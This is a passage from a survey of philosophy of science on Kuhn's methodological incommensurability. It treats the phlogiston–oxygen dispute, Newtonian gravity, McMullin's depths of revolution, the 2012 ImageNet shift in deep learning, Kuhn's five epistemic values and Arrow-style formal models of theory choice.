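Pyle finds much common ground between the two sides, including shared problems and shared ideals of explanation. His best evidence is what opponents conceded. Kirwan granted that Lavoisier's theory was simpler, though he warned against "a false shew of simplicity". He evidently understood the word as Lavoisier did but thought simplicity mattered less than fidelity to the facts. When Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791, he applied a test that any follower of Lavoisier could have applied, saying that he knew of no clear and decisive experiment to show that fixed air forms from oxygen and phlogiston, as his own theory required.

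Chang thinks the two sides did use different standards and counts the episode as a clear case of methodological incommensurability. He also doubts that simplicity was as neutral as Pyle makes it. In a typical reaction, Pyle counts three ingredients in Lavoisier's account and four in the later phlogiston theories, which accepted oxygen but kept phlogiston. Chang replies that Lavoisier also believed in a substance of heat (caloric) and a substance of light, whereas some phlogiston chemists used phlogiston in place of caloric. Depending on what one counts, Lavoisier's account could have four ingredients and the phlogiston account three. Pyle has a partial answer, that chemists needed something like caloric anyway to explain why melting and boiling absorb heat. But the exchange shows that chemists who agreed on the value of simplicity still had no agreed way to measure it.

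In his 2012 book, Chang lists the problems and values of the phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier's party. Both groups wanted to explain burning, the formation of calxes and the recovery of metals. Phlogiston chemists also cared about the weather, while Lavoisier's party cared more about the chemistry of salts. Chang associates Lavoisier's party with simplicity and novelty, and their opponents with completeness and caution about discarding established ideas.

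Kusch objects that phlogiston chemists never formed a single school with shared values. Stahl, the French chemists who followed him, and the British chemists who studied gases had different aims and methods, and even Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley disagreed about what phlogiston was. This objection also damages Kuhn's argument, because if people who shared a belief in phlogiston had different standards, those standards can hardly have come from that belief.

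Pyle and Chang disagree less about standards than about the verdict. Pyle accepts that the chemists gave different weights to different problems, and he thinks this happens whenever scientists choose between theories. He argues that such differences prevent a decision only when the evidence is fairly even. He thinks it was no longer even by the late 1780s, because defenders of phlogiston had to give more and more weight to fewer and fewer problems. One of the last of these problems was an inflammable gas from charcoal that Lavoisier could not explain, which chemists identified as carbon monoxide in 1800.

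Chang answers with a list of Lavoisier's failures. Lavoisier thought that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas as it condenses, but gunpowder burns without any gas around it. He thought that all acids contain oxygen, but nobody could extract any from muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid), because it has none. Chang concludes that a clear verdict would require an agreed measure of how well a theory fits all the phenomena, which chemists did not have. That seems too demanding, since people often reasonably judge one candidate better than another without a formula for adding up their merits. Still, Chang's list makes it hard to believe that the evidence alone compelled every competent chemist to accept Lavoisier's theory by 1789.

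Chang also denies that the profession converted quickly or unanimously, and names 24 chemists and other natural philosophers who held out, hesitated or found new grounds for opposing Lavoisier. Kusch answers that three of them had died by 1786 and that a list means little without a total. For France he cites the historian Carleton Perrin, who counted 45 authors who had accepted Lavoisier's central claims by 1789, another 24 who declared support in the 1790s, and six who continued to resist. Kusch adds that chemists had reasons to trust Lavoisier's results as well as reasons drawn directly from experiments. The number of converts cannot show that they were right, but the timing of their conversions suggests why they converted. Pyle dates the conversions of three leading French chemists, Claude-Louis Berthollet, Antoine-François de Fourcroy and Guyton, to 1785, 1786 and 1787, soon after the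 discovery about water, and says that converts cited the theory's new power to explain. They seem to have judged the new theory by a standard they already held.

Scholars still disagree about the Chemical Revolution. In *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, Jacoby calls Kusch's reading sociological and Chang's pluralist, because Chang thinks chemists should have kept both theories. Jacoby adds a third, deflationist reading by the historian Ursula Klein. *Pluralism in Historiography* uses the defeat of phlogiston to illustrate how case studies can conflict on the facts as well as the philosophical conclusions. A philosopher who wants to test Kuhn's claims on this case therefore has to choose among histories, some of them written with a view of Kuhn already in mind.

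### The question that chemists stopped asking

Kuhn's main example of a lost question is why metals are alike. Pyle replies that phlogiston theory explained what metals have in common but not what acids have in common, while oxygen theory did the reverse, so he thinks the two failures offset each other. The symmetry may not be exact, since Doppelt credits the older chemistry with an account of why metals take on acid qualities in some reactions. And a chemist who cared more about metals than about acids would still have counted the exchange as a loss.

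Pyle's reply also shows that Lavoisier had not given up the old standard of explanation. He explained acids as Stahl had explained metals, by a common ingredient that carries the common quality. For acids this ingredient was oxygen, whose name means "acid-former". His table of simple substances included a "muriatic radical", the unknown substance he expected chemists to find when they removed the oxygen from muriatic acid. Both sides in the debate of the 1780s thus believed that a chemical theory should explain shared qualities by shared ingredients.

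Chemists stopped requiring explanations by common ingredients only after the dispute between Priestley and Lavoisier. Humphry Davy's electrical experiments in the early nineteenth century discredited the oxygen theory of acids, and the requirement lapsed in the chemistry that followed Dalton. Kuhn was therefore right that a standard changed, but it changed too late to have settled the dispute. The change may even have had the kind of justification Siegel described. If explanations by common ingredients had failed first for metals and then for acids, chemists had a reason to stop requiring them that did not depend on accepting oxygen.

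The question came back in the twentieth century, when physicists explained that metals shine and conduct electricity because some of their electrons move freely through the solid. These electrons resemble phlogiston, which was supposed to be a common ingredient that gave metals their qualities. Chang has argued that chemists might have understood electricity sooner if they had kept phlogiston. Kusch doubts it, because eighteenth-century ideas connecting phlogiston with electricity had little in common with one another. He adds that Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the subject, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Whoever is right, chemists may have lost little by setting the question aside for a century, since nobody in 1790 knew of electrons and so nobody could have given the modern answer.

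### The demand for a mechanism of gravity

In physics, too, a standard changed after the theory that violated it had won support. René Descartes taught that matter acts only by contact, and explained the planets' orbits by a whirlpool of fine matter that carries them round the sun. Newton's *Principia* of 1687 offered no mechanism to replace the whirlpool, and Doppelt notes that Newtonians at first accepted the demand for a mechanical explanation. Newton himself wrote to the theologian Richard Bentley in the 1690s that it was absurd to suppose one body could act on another through empty space with nothing to carry the action.

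Newton's theory therefore did badly by a standard that both sides originally held, but won support by other standards they shared. Newton argued in the *Principia* that a whirlpool of fluid could not produce Kepler's relation between a planet's distance from the sun and the length of its year. Cartesians took this objection seriously and spent decades revising their whirlpool theory to fit Kepler's laws, which would have been pointless if they had thought that only a mechanism mattered. The two sides disagreed about how to weigh a missing mechanism against accurate prediction, and as the predictions accumulated, the missing mechanism bothered physicists less.

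Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, describes gravity as an effect of the way matter curves space and time. Bodies that nothing pushes or pulls follow the straightest available paths through the curved region. Gravity's influence spreads no faster than light, so the theory contains no action at a distance. Doppelt counts this as an explanation of gravity that keeps everything Newtonian physics had achieved.

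General relativity would have only half satisfied Descartes. It removes the action at a distance that he and Newton both disliked, but it does so without any matter that pushes the planets along. Einstein was also answering a slightly different question from the one Newtonians had dropped. Descartes rejected action at a distance because of his theory of matter, whereas Einstein had to reject instantaneous attraction because his 1905 theory of relativity ruled out influences faster than light. Each of these standards of explanation depended on a theory about the world, as Kuhn's second premise says. But evidence can support or undermine such a theory, so it can also bear on the standard.

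### McMullin's scale of revolutions

The philosopher Ernan McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, sorts Kuhn's revolutions by depth, meaning how much of the paradigm they change:

- In a shallow revolution, scientists change some procedures and expectations. McMullin's example is Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895. Physicists kept their theory of electromagnetism, and nobody disputed how to test whether the rays were real.
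- In an intermediate revolution, a new general theory reorganises a field, but both sides broadly agree on what counts as evidence. His examples are the oxygen theory and the theory of electricity that followed the invention of the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge.
- In a deep revolution, scientists also change their view of what makes a theory good and how to justify one. His example is the century and a half between Copernicus' book of 1543 and Newton's *Principia*.

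The deep case comes closest to what Kuhn described. Aristotelians wanted natural philosophy to prove its conclusions from the causes and natures of things as ordinary experience reveals them. Galileo described idealised situations, such as motion without resistance, and relied on measurement and mathematics in ways they considered illegitimate. Even the idea of a merely probable theory was unfamiliar. McMullin remarks that Galileo had to claim he had demonstrated the earth's motion to be taken seriously, although his arguments were not demonstrations. Later in the century, writers such as Robert Boyle and Christiaan Huygens pointed to other marks of a good theory, including unifying different phenomena and leading to new discoveries.

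The aims of astronomy also changed. McMullin points out that for centuries people had treated prediction and explanation as separate and even opposed aims. Scientists learned from the success of the new astronomy that one theory could do both. He calls this an empirical discovery about the universe, because nobody could have known it beforehand.

If the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence, it is unclear how either could have persuaded the other. McMullin answers that Galileo first attacked Aristotle's physics on its own terms, then offered an alternative that did better by criteria an Aristotelian might be brought to accept. Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638) contains a famous example of such an attack. If heavier bodies naturally fall faster, as Aristotle held, then a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy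 stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. The argument relies only on consistency, which Aristotelians prized as much as Galileo did, and needs no measurements or idealised mathematics. Such arguments could weaken the old physics, but they could not show that measurement and mathematics were the right way to replace it. On McMullin's account, the new methods gained authority gradually, through the success of the theories built with them.

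McMullin concludes that only deep revolutions alter the rules by which scientists appraise theories. This is partly true by definition, because he calls a revolution deep when it alters those rules. His substantial claim is that such revolutions are very rare. He suggests that science may have needed only one, and that twentieth-century physics, including the dispute between Niels Bohr and Einstein over quantum theory, went less deep.

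The claim holds up well for X-rays. For chemistry, it depends on what counts as a rule. McMullin judges that Priestley and Lavoisier applied the same sorts of criteria, and the evidence from measured weights and from Kirwan's concessions supports him. But if the rules include views on which problems a theory has to solve, chemists did change them after Lavoisier. McMullin also allows that the two men may have given different importance to the criteria they shared. That can be enough to make them rank the theories in opposite orders, so an intermediate revolution may still involve the milder kind of methodological incommensurability.

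Rules of appraisal can also change without a deep revolution. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many physicists came to accept the method of hypotheses, which allows scientists to support claims about unobservable things by testing the claims' consequences, without rejecting Newton's physics. Medicine later acquired the double-blind trial, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who receives the real treatment. Pyle argues that medieval doctors would have understood the point of this rule at once, because they already knew that imagination can affect a patient's health. Such a rule serves an aim that people already have. The depth of a revolution is therefore a poor guide to whether the rules will change, though it may better indicate how hard the two sides will find it to agree on the change.

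McMullin quotes Kuhn's later comment that value change is usually "a belated and largely unconscious concomitant of theory choice", and smaller than the change of theory. The timing he describes fits most of these cases. Chemists stopped asking about shared qualities, and physicists stopped asking for a mechanism of gravity, after they had accepted the new theories. It fits the use of the balance in chemistry less well, because that standard seems to have come before the new theory.

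### Deep learning and the 2012 ImageNet contest

A more recent case is the rise of deep learning, a form of machine learning in which artificial neural networks with many layers extract patterns from data. Dotan and Milli (2020) argued in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that researchers changed their criteria of success as deep learning took over from its rivals.

The turning point came at ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Nobody entered a deep learning program in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8 per cent. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. But a different deep learning team had won four image-recognition contests in the sixteen months before AlexNet's win and attracted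 much less attention, so winning alone doesn't explain AlexNet's influence.

Dotan and Milli pointed to the scale of the ImageNet contest, which used about 1.46 million images in 2010, while an older and better-established contest used fewer than 20,000 that year. Deep learning tends to do best with a great deal of data and computing power, and some rival methods do better with less, so the ranking of methods can depend on which data collections researchers choose for the test. After 2012 they increasingly chose large ones, and the computing power behind leading results went from doubling about every two years to doubling about every three and a half months. Dotan and Milli described this as incommensurability without any barrier of language, since the researchers understood one another but disagreed about the conditions of a fair comparison.

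The evidence that the case for deep learning was circular is weaker than the evidence that standards changed. The organisers had set up their large-scale test before any deep learning program entered it, and AlexNet won by the same measure of error as everyone else. Some researchers had doubted in 2009 that such a large collection of images was worth having, and the 2012 contest gave them a reason to reconsider. That result could not show that accuracy matters more than the drawbacks of achieving it. Dotan and Milli noted that someone might object to larger collections of data because of privacy, or to more computing because it affects the environment and gives rich companies an advantage.

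Dotan later joined a group led by Abeba Birhane that examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers. The group reported in 2022 that the papers justified the research mainly by qualities such as performance and generality, and seldom discussed possible harms. This supports the view that the field had come to value performance above most other things, but doesn't show that deep learning caused this.

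## Kuhn's later view: shared values that do not dictate a choice

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, accused Kuhn of turning theory choice into "a matter of mob psychology", and others made similar complaints. Kuhn answered them in a lecture of 1973, which he published as *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He said that his critics had totally misunderstood him. He agreed with the traditional view that scientists share standard criteria for judging theories, and denied only that these criteria can dictate each scientist's choice. He named five, without claiming that the list was complete:

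- accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing observations and experiments, in quality as well as quantity;
- consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters;
- scope: its consequences extend far beyond the facts and laws that it was first meant to explain;
- simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated and confused;
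- fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

Philosophers often call such features epistemic values, because scientists value them as signs of knowledge. Kuhn gave two reasons why scientists who share these values still disagree. Each value is imprecise, so scientists can reasonably differ about which theory satisfies it better. The values can also conflict, for example when one theory is more accurate and its rival has broader scope.

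### Ptolemy and Copernicus by Kuhn's criteria

Kuhn thought that accuracy came closest to deciding between theories, but he did not think it favoured either the Copernican or the Ptolemaic system before Kepler's work. Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, says that Copernicus's system was slightly more accurate at first because he used more recent observations, but that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have matched it by adjusting the older system. Kepler improved the sun-centred system because he had already chosen it on other grounds. Kuhn remarked that if nobody had chosen it on such grounds, the gain in accuracy would never have happened.

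Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems were both internally consistent, but Copernicus's moving earth contradicted the physics of the time. That physics relied on a stationary earth at the centre of the universe to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly across the sky. Consistency with accepted theory therefore clearly favoured Ptolemy, but only because of what else people believed in 1543. After Newton, the same criterion favoured a moving earth.

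Whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depended on what astronomers counted. If they counted the labour of calculating where a planet would be on a given night, the systems were about equal. Kuhn contrasted this with the number of circles each system needed to explain the most obvious features of the planets' motions, which was one per planet for Copernicus and two for Ptolemy. Mars, for example, usually moves eastward against the stars but sometimes stops and moves backward for some weeks. Ptolemy explained this with a large circle around the earth and a smaller one, the epicycle, whose centre travels along the large one. Copernicus gave Mars and the earth one circle each around the sun, so that Mars appears to move backward when the earth overtakes it.

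Around 1543 the criteria therefore gave these results:

| Criterion | System it favoured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Neither clearly |
| Internal consistency | Neither |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Ptolemy's |
| Simplicity, measured by the labour of calculation | Neither |
| Simplicity, measured by the circles needed for the main motions | Copernicus' |

Two astronomers who both valued simplicity could thus disagree about whether Copernicus' system was simpler. Kuhn thought professional astronomers would more naturally consider the labour of calculation, since that was their job, but that the smaller number of circles was vital to Kepler and Galileo. Even astronomers who agreed to count circles had to decide whether having fewer was worth a conflict with physics.

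The result also depends on which criteria are on the list. In a 1957 book, Kuhn had called the early appeal of Copernicus' system aesthetic and the choice between the systems a matter of taste. McMullin replies that Copernicus gave explanations where Ptolemy had only assumptions. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun. Ptolemy reproduced this by keeping the centres of their epicycles on the line from the earth to the sun, but nothing else in his system gave a reason for doing so. In Copernicus' system, the two planets stay near the sun because their orbits lie inside the earth's. Kepler added that every planet in Ptolemy's system has one circular motion that takes exactly a year. This would be a strange coincidence if the planets moved independently, but observers who circle the sun once a year should expect it.

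McMullin treats this advantage as a separate criterion, coherence, meaning the absence of assumptions added only to fit the facts. If he is right, Copernicus had a better case in 1543 than a count of circles suggests, though that case still had to outweigh the conflict with physics.

### Rules and values

Kuhn concluded that the criteria function as values, not rules. A rule, in his sense, determines a choice, so anyone who applies it correctly to the same facts gets the same answer. "Prefer the system whose predictions for Mars have the smaller average error" would be a rule. A value influences a choice without determining it. Kuhn compared the criteria with political values such as freedom of speech and the preservation of life. Two judges who hold both values may disagree about whether to ban a speech that could start a riot.

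Kuhn therefore denied that there is an algorithm for choosing theories, a fixed procedure that would lead every scientist to the same decision. He thought that to explain why one astronomer followed Copernicus and another did not, a historian has to look beyond the shared criteria to the astronomers' earlier research, philosophical views and personalities.

Critics took this as an admission that theory choice is subjective. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey reports Kuhn's answer that judgement is different from taste. People need no reason to prefer coffee to tea, but a scientist who prefers one theory to another must be able to show the basis for that judgement, and colleagues can dispute it.

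### Why the values have to change slowly

Shared values could not guide a revolution if they changed along with the theories. Kuhn took them to be roughly permanent, provided the list is short and the descriptions are vague. Scientists have long wanted accuracy, for example, but they have changed their minds about how much to demand and where. McMullin notes the irony that this claim of permanence is too strong for two of Kuhn's critics, Laudan and Shapere. Both hold that the values for judging theories can change without limit, as long as scientists have reasons for each change.

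Kuhn accepted that new theories cause some of the changes in scientists' values. He described this as a feedback loop, since scientists also use their values to choose theories. He thought the loop harmless because values usually change later than theories, and by less. Suppose astronomers chose a theory by the values they held in 1600, and its success led them to demand more exact predictions by 1700. Their argument for the theory was not circular, because their choice did not depend on the later demand.

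Kuhn also admitted that if values changed as quickly and completely as theories, scientists would be choosing both at once, and "neither could provide justification for the other". Any defence of the new theory would rest on the new values, which could themselves be defended only by appeal to the theory.

McMullin asks whether the stability of the values is a historical fact or a necessary feature of science. Kuhn's wording suggests both. If it is only a historical fact, a future revolution could change theories and values together, and Kuhn's account would give scientists no way to justify it. If it is part of the definition of science, such a change would end science rather than be a revolution within it, but the people involved would still have to decide whether to accept the change. McMullin adds that nobody can say how large a change of values would be safe without knowing how theories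 cause such changes, and Kuhn did not examine this in detail.

### How much of the 1962 argument survives

Sankey reads the later position as a modification of the earlier one. In 1962 Kuhn held that supporters of rival paradigms lack a shared set of standards. In 1977 he accepted that they have one, though he still thought it was not enough to settle the debate. This change greatly weakened the claim that each paradigm supplies its own standards, on which the charge of circularity depended. For example, an astronomer who defends Copernicus by counting circles is appealing to simplicity, which Ptolemy's followers also valued.

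Part of the change, however, is only in how Kuhn described the cases. In 1962 he said that one paradigm required chemists to explain why metals are alike and the other did not. In 1977 he treated the same example as a matter of accuracy, saying that each theory matched experience better in one area and that chemists had to decide which area mattered more. The historical facts are the same, but Kuhn now described the chemists as applying one standard differently rather than holding different standards.

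Kuhn could redescribe almost any change of standards in this way by describing the shared standard vaguely enough, so the permanence of the five values is weaker evidence of continuity than it first appears. Descartes' followers and nineteenth-century physicists all wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted knowledge. But Descartes' followers took it as known that matter acts only by contact, so they applied the requirement very differently.

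The later view also makes revolutions less distinctive. McMullin points out that scientists also apply vague and conflicting criteria in ordinary disputes, such as those about how the moon formed or what caused the end-Cretaceous mass extinction. He suspects that disagreements range from the easily settled to the nearly intractable, with no sharp line between puzzle-solving and revolution. If so, the 1977 argument supports the milder kind of methodological incommensurability as much for disputes within a paradigm as for revolutions. To show that revolutions are harder to judge, Kuhn would still need the differences over problems and explanations that he described in 1962.

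### What imprecise standards can still exclude

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan examined four of Kuhn's arguments that shared rules of method cannot settle a choice between theories, and thought each showed less than Kuhn claimed.

One of Kuhn's arguments was that standards are ambiguous. Laudan agreed that simplicity is ambiguous, but replied that other standards, such as logical consistency, are much clearer. Even a vague standard can apply clearly in some cases. People who cannot agree on exactly who counts as tall will still agree that someone over two metres does.

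Kuhn also argued that the rules for choosing between theories conflict. Laudan objected that Kuhn had given no general reason to expect this whenever scientists make such a choice. Consistency and simplicity favoured different astronomical systems in 1543, but no longer did once Newton's physics had removed the objection to a moving earth.

Kuhn had also argued that standards shift from one paradigm to the next. Laudan answered that communities with different standards may still rank two theories in the same order. A paradigm may also fall short of its own supporters' standards, as Newton's theory did while his followers still wanted a mechanism for gravity.

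Finally, Kuhn had argued that rival groups give different weights to the same problems. Laudan distinguished a problem's importance to people from its weight as evidence. A sixteenth-century bishop might have cared most about the date of Easter, which depends on the sun and moon, but this did not make their motions a better test of astronomical theories than the motion of Mars. The distinction works well where people differ only in their interests, but less well against Descartes' followers, who thought the missing mechanism was itself a reason to doubt Newton's theory.

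Laudan argued that rules can exclude many theories even when they do not single out one. For example, he held that the rules and evidence of biology do not show evolutionary theory to be uniquely correct, but do exclude the claim that the earth is only ten or twenty thousand years old. This matters because scientists choose among the few theories that someone has proposed, not among all possible ones, so when there are only two, excluding one settles the choice.

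That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that shared standards never decide between rival paradigms. But they do not always decide, and in 1543 they ruled out neither system. Kuhn himself may not have thought that they never decide. McMullin quotes his 1969 remark that his position did not rule out the reasons for a new theory being "ultimately decisive for the group". Kuhn and Laudan could therefore agree that shared standards often decide in the end, but disagree about how early in a dispute they become strong enough.

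### Norton's objection to the word "values"

Norton accepts that scientists use criteria like Kuhn's, but objects to calling them values. People usually pursue a value for its own sake, whereas scientists should want simple theories only if simplicity helps them find true ones. The word also suggests a free choice, as when one community values self-sacrifice and another doesn't, and neither is mistaken about the facts. Communities can't choose in this way which criteria lead to truth, because a community that agreed to base its predictions on animal entrails would still make bad predictions.

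In notes for a seminar at the University of Pittsburgh (2011), Norton imagined a cult whose doctrines are fantasies. Its members may share a stable set of vague values, weigh them against one another, and give reasons for their views in long disputes over doctrine. Norton argued that Kuhn's account would fit the cult as well as it fits scientists, so it cannot explain why scientists learn so much more about the world.

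Kuhn said he could not explain this success without solving the problem of induction, which asks what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Norton replies that we can justify particular criteria without solving the general problem. If a theory contradicts itself, for instance, at least one of its claims is false, so anyone who wants the truth has a reason to avoid contradictions. He thinks simplicity needs a more local justification, because it is a good guide only where it stands in for particular background facts about the subject.

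A defender of Kuhn could begin with his 1983 essay. As McMullin explains, Kuhn argued there that people learn the word "science" along with words such as "art" and "medicine", by learning how these activities differ. A group that stopped trying to describe nature accurately might be doing something worthwhile, but it would not be doing science. Scientists are therefore not free to drop accuracy, and Norton's cult, which probably does not value it, is not a science on Kuhn's account. Kuhn also held that scientists learn their values partly from doing research, so a community can discover that it has been looking for the wrong things in a theory. He used the word "value" to describe how a criterion affects a choice, which leaves open where the criterion comes from.

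This reply deals better with free choice than with truth. Even if science is by definition concerned with accuracy, it does not follow that simpler or more fruitful theories are more likely to be true. Sankey makes a similar criticism. He grants that Kuhn's values are objective in a minimal sense, because they concern features that theories have regardless of what scientists think of them. But he finds nothing in Kuhn that connects these values with truth or knowledge.

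Kuhn may not have wanted such a connection, since he thought that later theories solve more puzzles without coming closer to what really exists. But he could have argued that simple theories help scientists solve puzzles, a claim that historians could test. McMullin similarly treats some values as means to prediction and explanation. Norton is right that Kuhn did not justify his criteria, but calling them values did not prevent him or anyone else from justifying them.

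### Choosing which theories to pursue

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, argue that Kuhn did not clearly separate accepting a theory from pursuing it (working to develop and test it). An astronomer in 1543, for example, could work on Copernicus' system without believing it. Duerr and Fischer keep Kuhn's values, add others such as explanatory power, and use them only to decide what to pursue. For that purpose, a theory need not yet be accurate or fruitful, as long as there are signs that further work could make it so.

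Duerr and Fischer compare pursuing an idea to making an investment. Scientists put in mental effort, and they need less of it if the idea is simple or resembles something they already understand. The return is the virtues that the finished theory would probably have. Duerr and Fischer prefer this test to Laudan's 1977 proposal that scientists judge a theory's promise by how fast it is solving problems. General relativity made little progress between about 1925 and 1955 and then became very productive. By Laudan's test it was not worth pursuing in those decades, but they point out that progress can be slow because too few people are working on a theory.

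Laudan had also complained that Kuhn's view gives every scientist a private set of reasons. Duerr and Fischer answer him by restricting how people may weigh the virtues. Evaluators must be expert and impartial. Their ranking of the virtues, their judgments about which past theories are outstanding, and their general beliefs about science must also agree with one another. Someone who ranks simplicity above everything else but most admires a very complicated theory has to reconsider one or the other.

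This prevents people from inventing weights to suit the theory they already like. It can also count against majority opinion. Duerr and Fischer cite the philosopher J. Brian Pitts, who argues that if physicists gave moderate weight to simplicity and to agreement with established ideas, one alternative to general relativity was more worth pursuing until the late 1910s. Careful evaluators may still disagree, but scientists who pursue different ideas spread the risk of failure.

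The restrictions work best when evaluators admire the same past theories. Duerr and Fischer expect that most will, and give Bohr's model of the atom and the theory of relativity as examples. But Kuhn counted exemplars as part of the paradigm, and in a deep revolution the two sides may start from different ones. An Aristotelian in 1600 might have taken Aristotle's physics as the model of good science and ranked consistency with it above simplicity. Galileo admired Archimedes' mathematical treatment of levers and floating bodies, and someone who started from that could have reached the opposite ranking. Each could have made his own judgements consistent without bringing them closer to his opponent's. Both could reasonably have continued their research, but a student who asked them which theory to believe would have received two well-considered and incompatible answers.

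## Formal models of theory choice when standards differ

Scientists who weigh the same criteria differently may still choose the same theory. An invented example shows when they will. Suppose chemists give two theories marks out of ten for explaining the qualities of substances, and for explaining the weights of what goes into a reaction and what comes out:

| Theory | Qualities | Weights |
|---|---|---|
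| Old | 8 | 2 |
| New | 2 | 9 |

Let *q* be the share of the total importance that a chemist gives to qualities, which leaves 1 − *q* for weights. The old theory's total is 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 6*q*. The new theory's total is 2*q* + 9(1 − *q*), or 9 − 7*q*. The old theory therefore wins when *q* is more than 7/13, about 54 per cent, and loses when *q* is less.

A chemist who gives qualities 60 per cent of the weight prefers the old theory by 5.6 to 4.8, while one who gives them 50 per cent prefers the new theory by 5.5 to 5. A third chemist who gives them only 10 per cent also prefers the new theory, and so agrees with the second, although their standards are much further apart than those of the first two. People with different standards disagree about these theories only if the weight at which the theories score equally lies between their own weights.

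Now suppose a third theory earns 9 for both tasks, so its total is 9 whatever *q* is. A chemist who gives qualities no importance ranks it equal with the new theory, and every other chemist ranks it first. Different weightings alone therefore do not prevent agreement. Improving an existing theory can also bring chemists closer to agreement. If the new theory's mark for qualities rose from 2 to 5, only chemists who gave qualities more than 70 per cent would still prefer the old one.

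The marks are invented, but they match Kuhn's later description of the choice between phlogiston and oxygen. The calculation also assumes that chemists can trade a mark for qualities against a mark for weights. If they had marked weights out of five, the old and new theories would have earned 1 and 4.5, and the threshold would have been 7/19, about 37 per cent. The third theory would have won on either scale, but the choice between the other two depends on a scale that nobody has justified.

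### Arrow's theorem applied to theories

Scientists may know which of two theories is simpler without being able to say by how much. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asked whether such orderings are enough for a rational choice. He used a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about combining many people's preferences into one ranking for the whole group. In Okasha's version, the theories are the candidates and the criteria are the voters. A rule for choosing theories takes an ordering for each criterion and produces one overall ordering from best to worst, possibly with ties. Okasha thought that a reasonable rule should meet Arrow's four conditions:

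- unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ordering for every possible combination of orderings by the criteria;
- weak Pareto: a theory that beats another on every criterion ranks above it overall;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how they compare with each other on each criterion, and not on how they compare with a third theory;
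- non-dictatorship: no criterion is so powerful that a theory which does better on it always ranks higher overall.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more candidates. Majority rule, which prefers whichever of two theories wins on more criteria, shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose three criteria order three theories as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
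|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. These preferences form a cycle, so the theories cannot be ordered from best to worst. *Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'* presents a general argument that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Accepting this argument would make the cycle acceptable, but a scientist who had to choose one of the three theories would still have no reason to settle on any of them.

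Other rules avoid circles but violate independence. Suppose a theory gets two points for ranking first on a criterion, one for ranking second and none for ranking last. If two criteria rank the theories A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then A beats B by five points to four. If C moves above A on the third criterion, making the order B, C, A, then A and B tie at four points each. The result between A and B has changed even though their order relative to each other is the same on every criterion, which independence rules out.

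Kuhn's difficulty was that scientists could combine the criteria in too many acceptable ways. If Okasha's four conditions are right and scientists can only rank theories on each criterion, then no acceptable way exists, which would be worse for the rationality of science than anything Kuhn claimed.

One could reply that Kuhn's examples usually involve only two theories, for which majority rule meets all four conditions. Okasha points out that scientists often have more to choose from, as when climate researchers compare many models. Sixteenth-century astronomy soon had a third main system, Tycho Brahe's, in which the earth stayed at rest and the other planets circled the sun as it moved round the earth. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, considers it the best available system before Newton, because it fitted both the phases of Venus and the lack of any observed yearly shift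 in the stars' positions.

Another reply is to drop non-dictatorship, let accuracy decide, and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that measurements contain errors. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph, errors included, and then predict the next point badly. Scientists who want accurate predictions therefore have a reason to sometimes favor simplicity over fit with existing data.

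### Scores that carry more than rank order

Okasha's preferred way to avoid Arrow's result comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who traced the result to how little information the orderings contain. The orderings do not show how much better one candidate is than another, or how one voter's gain compares with another's loss. Sen found that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences does not help unless the rule can also compare preferences across voters to some extent. In theory choice, criteria take the place of voters, so the rule must be able to make some comparison between criteria.

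Statisticians have rules for weighing fit against simplicity. The Akaike criterion scores a hypothesis by the logarithm of its likelihood (the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true) minus the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, has two parameters, and a curve with an added *cx*² has three, so the curve scores higher only if it raises the logarithm by more than one. The rule thus fixes how much an extra parameter must improve the fit to justify the loss of simplicity, and there are mathematical arguments for the amount it requires.

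A weaker kind of comparison can also be enough. If each criterion has a natural zero and no negative scores, scientists can compare percentage changes even when the units are unrelated. In the invented example, they could multiply each theory's marks, which gives 16 for the old theory and 18 for the new one. Marking weights out of five would halve both products and leave the new theory ahead, so the arbitrary choice of scale no longer matters. But a chemist who cares more about qualities could square the mark for qualities before multiplying, and the old theory would win by 128 to 36. Okasha concludes more generally that richer information may avoid Arrow's problem but bring back Kuhn's, with many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose among them.

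The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that scientists can rarely compare criteria in the way Sen's solution requires. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, saw little real disagreement, since he had claimed only that scientists can sometimes make such comparisons. He had already allowed that scientists might have only orderings for the large choices that interested Kuhn.

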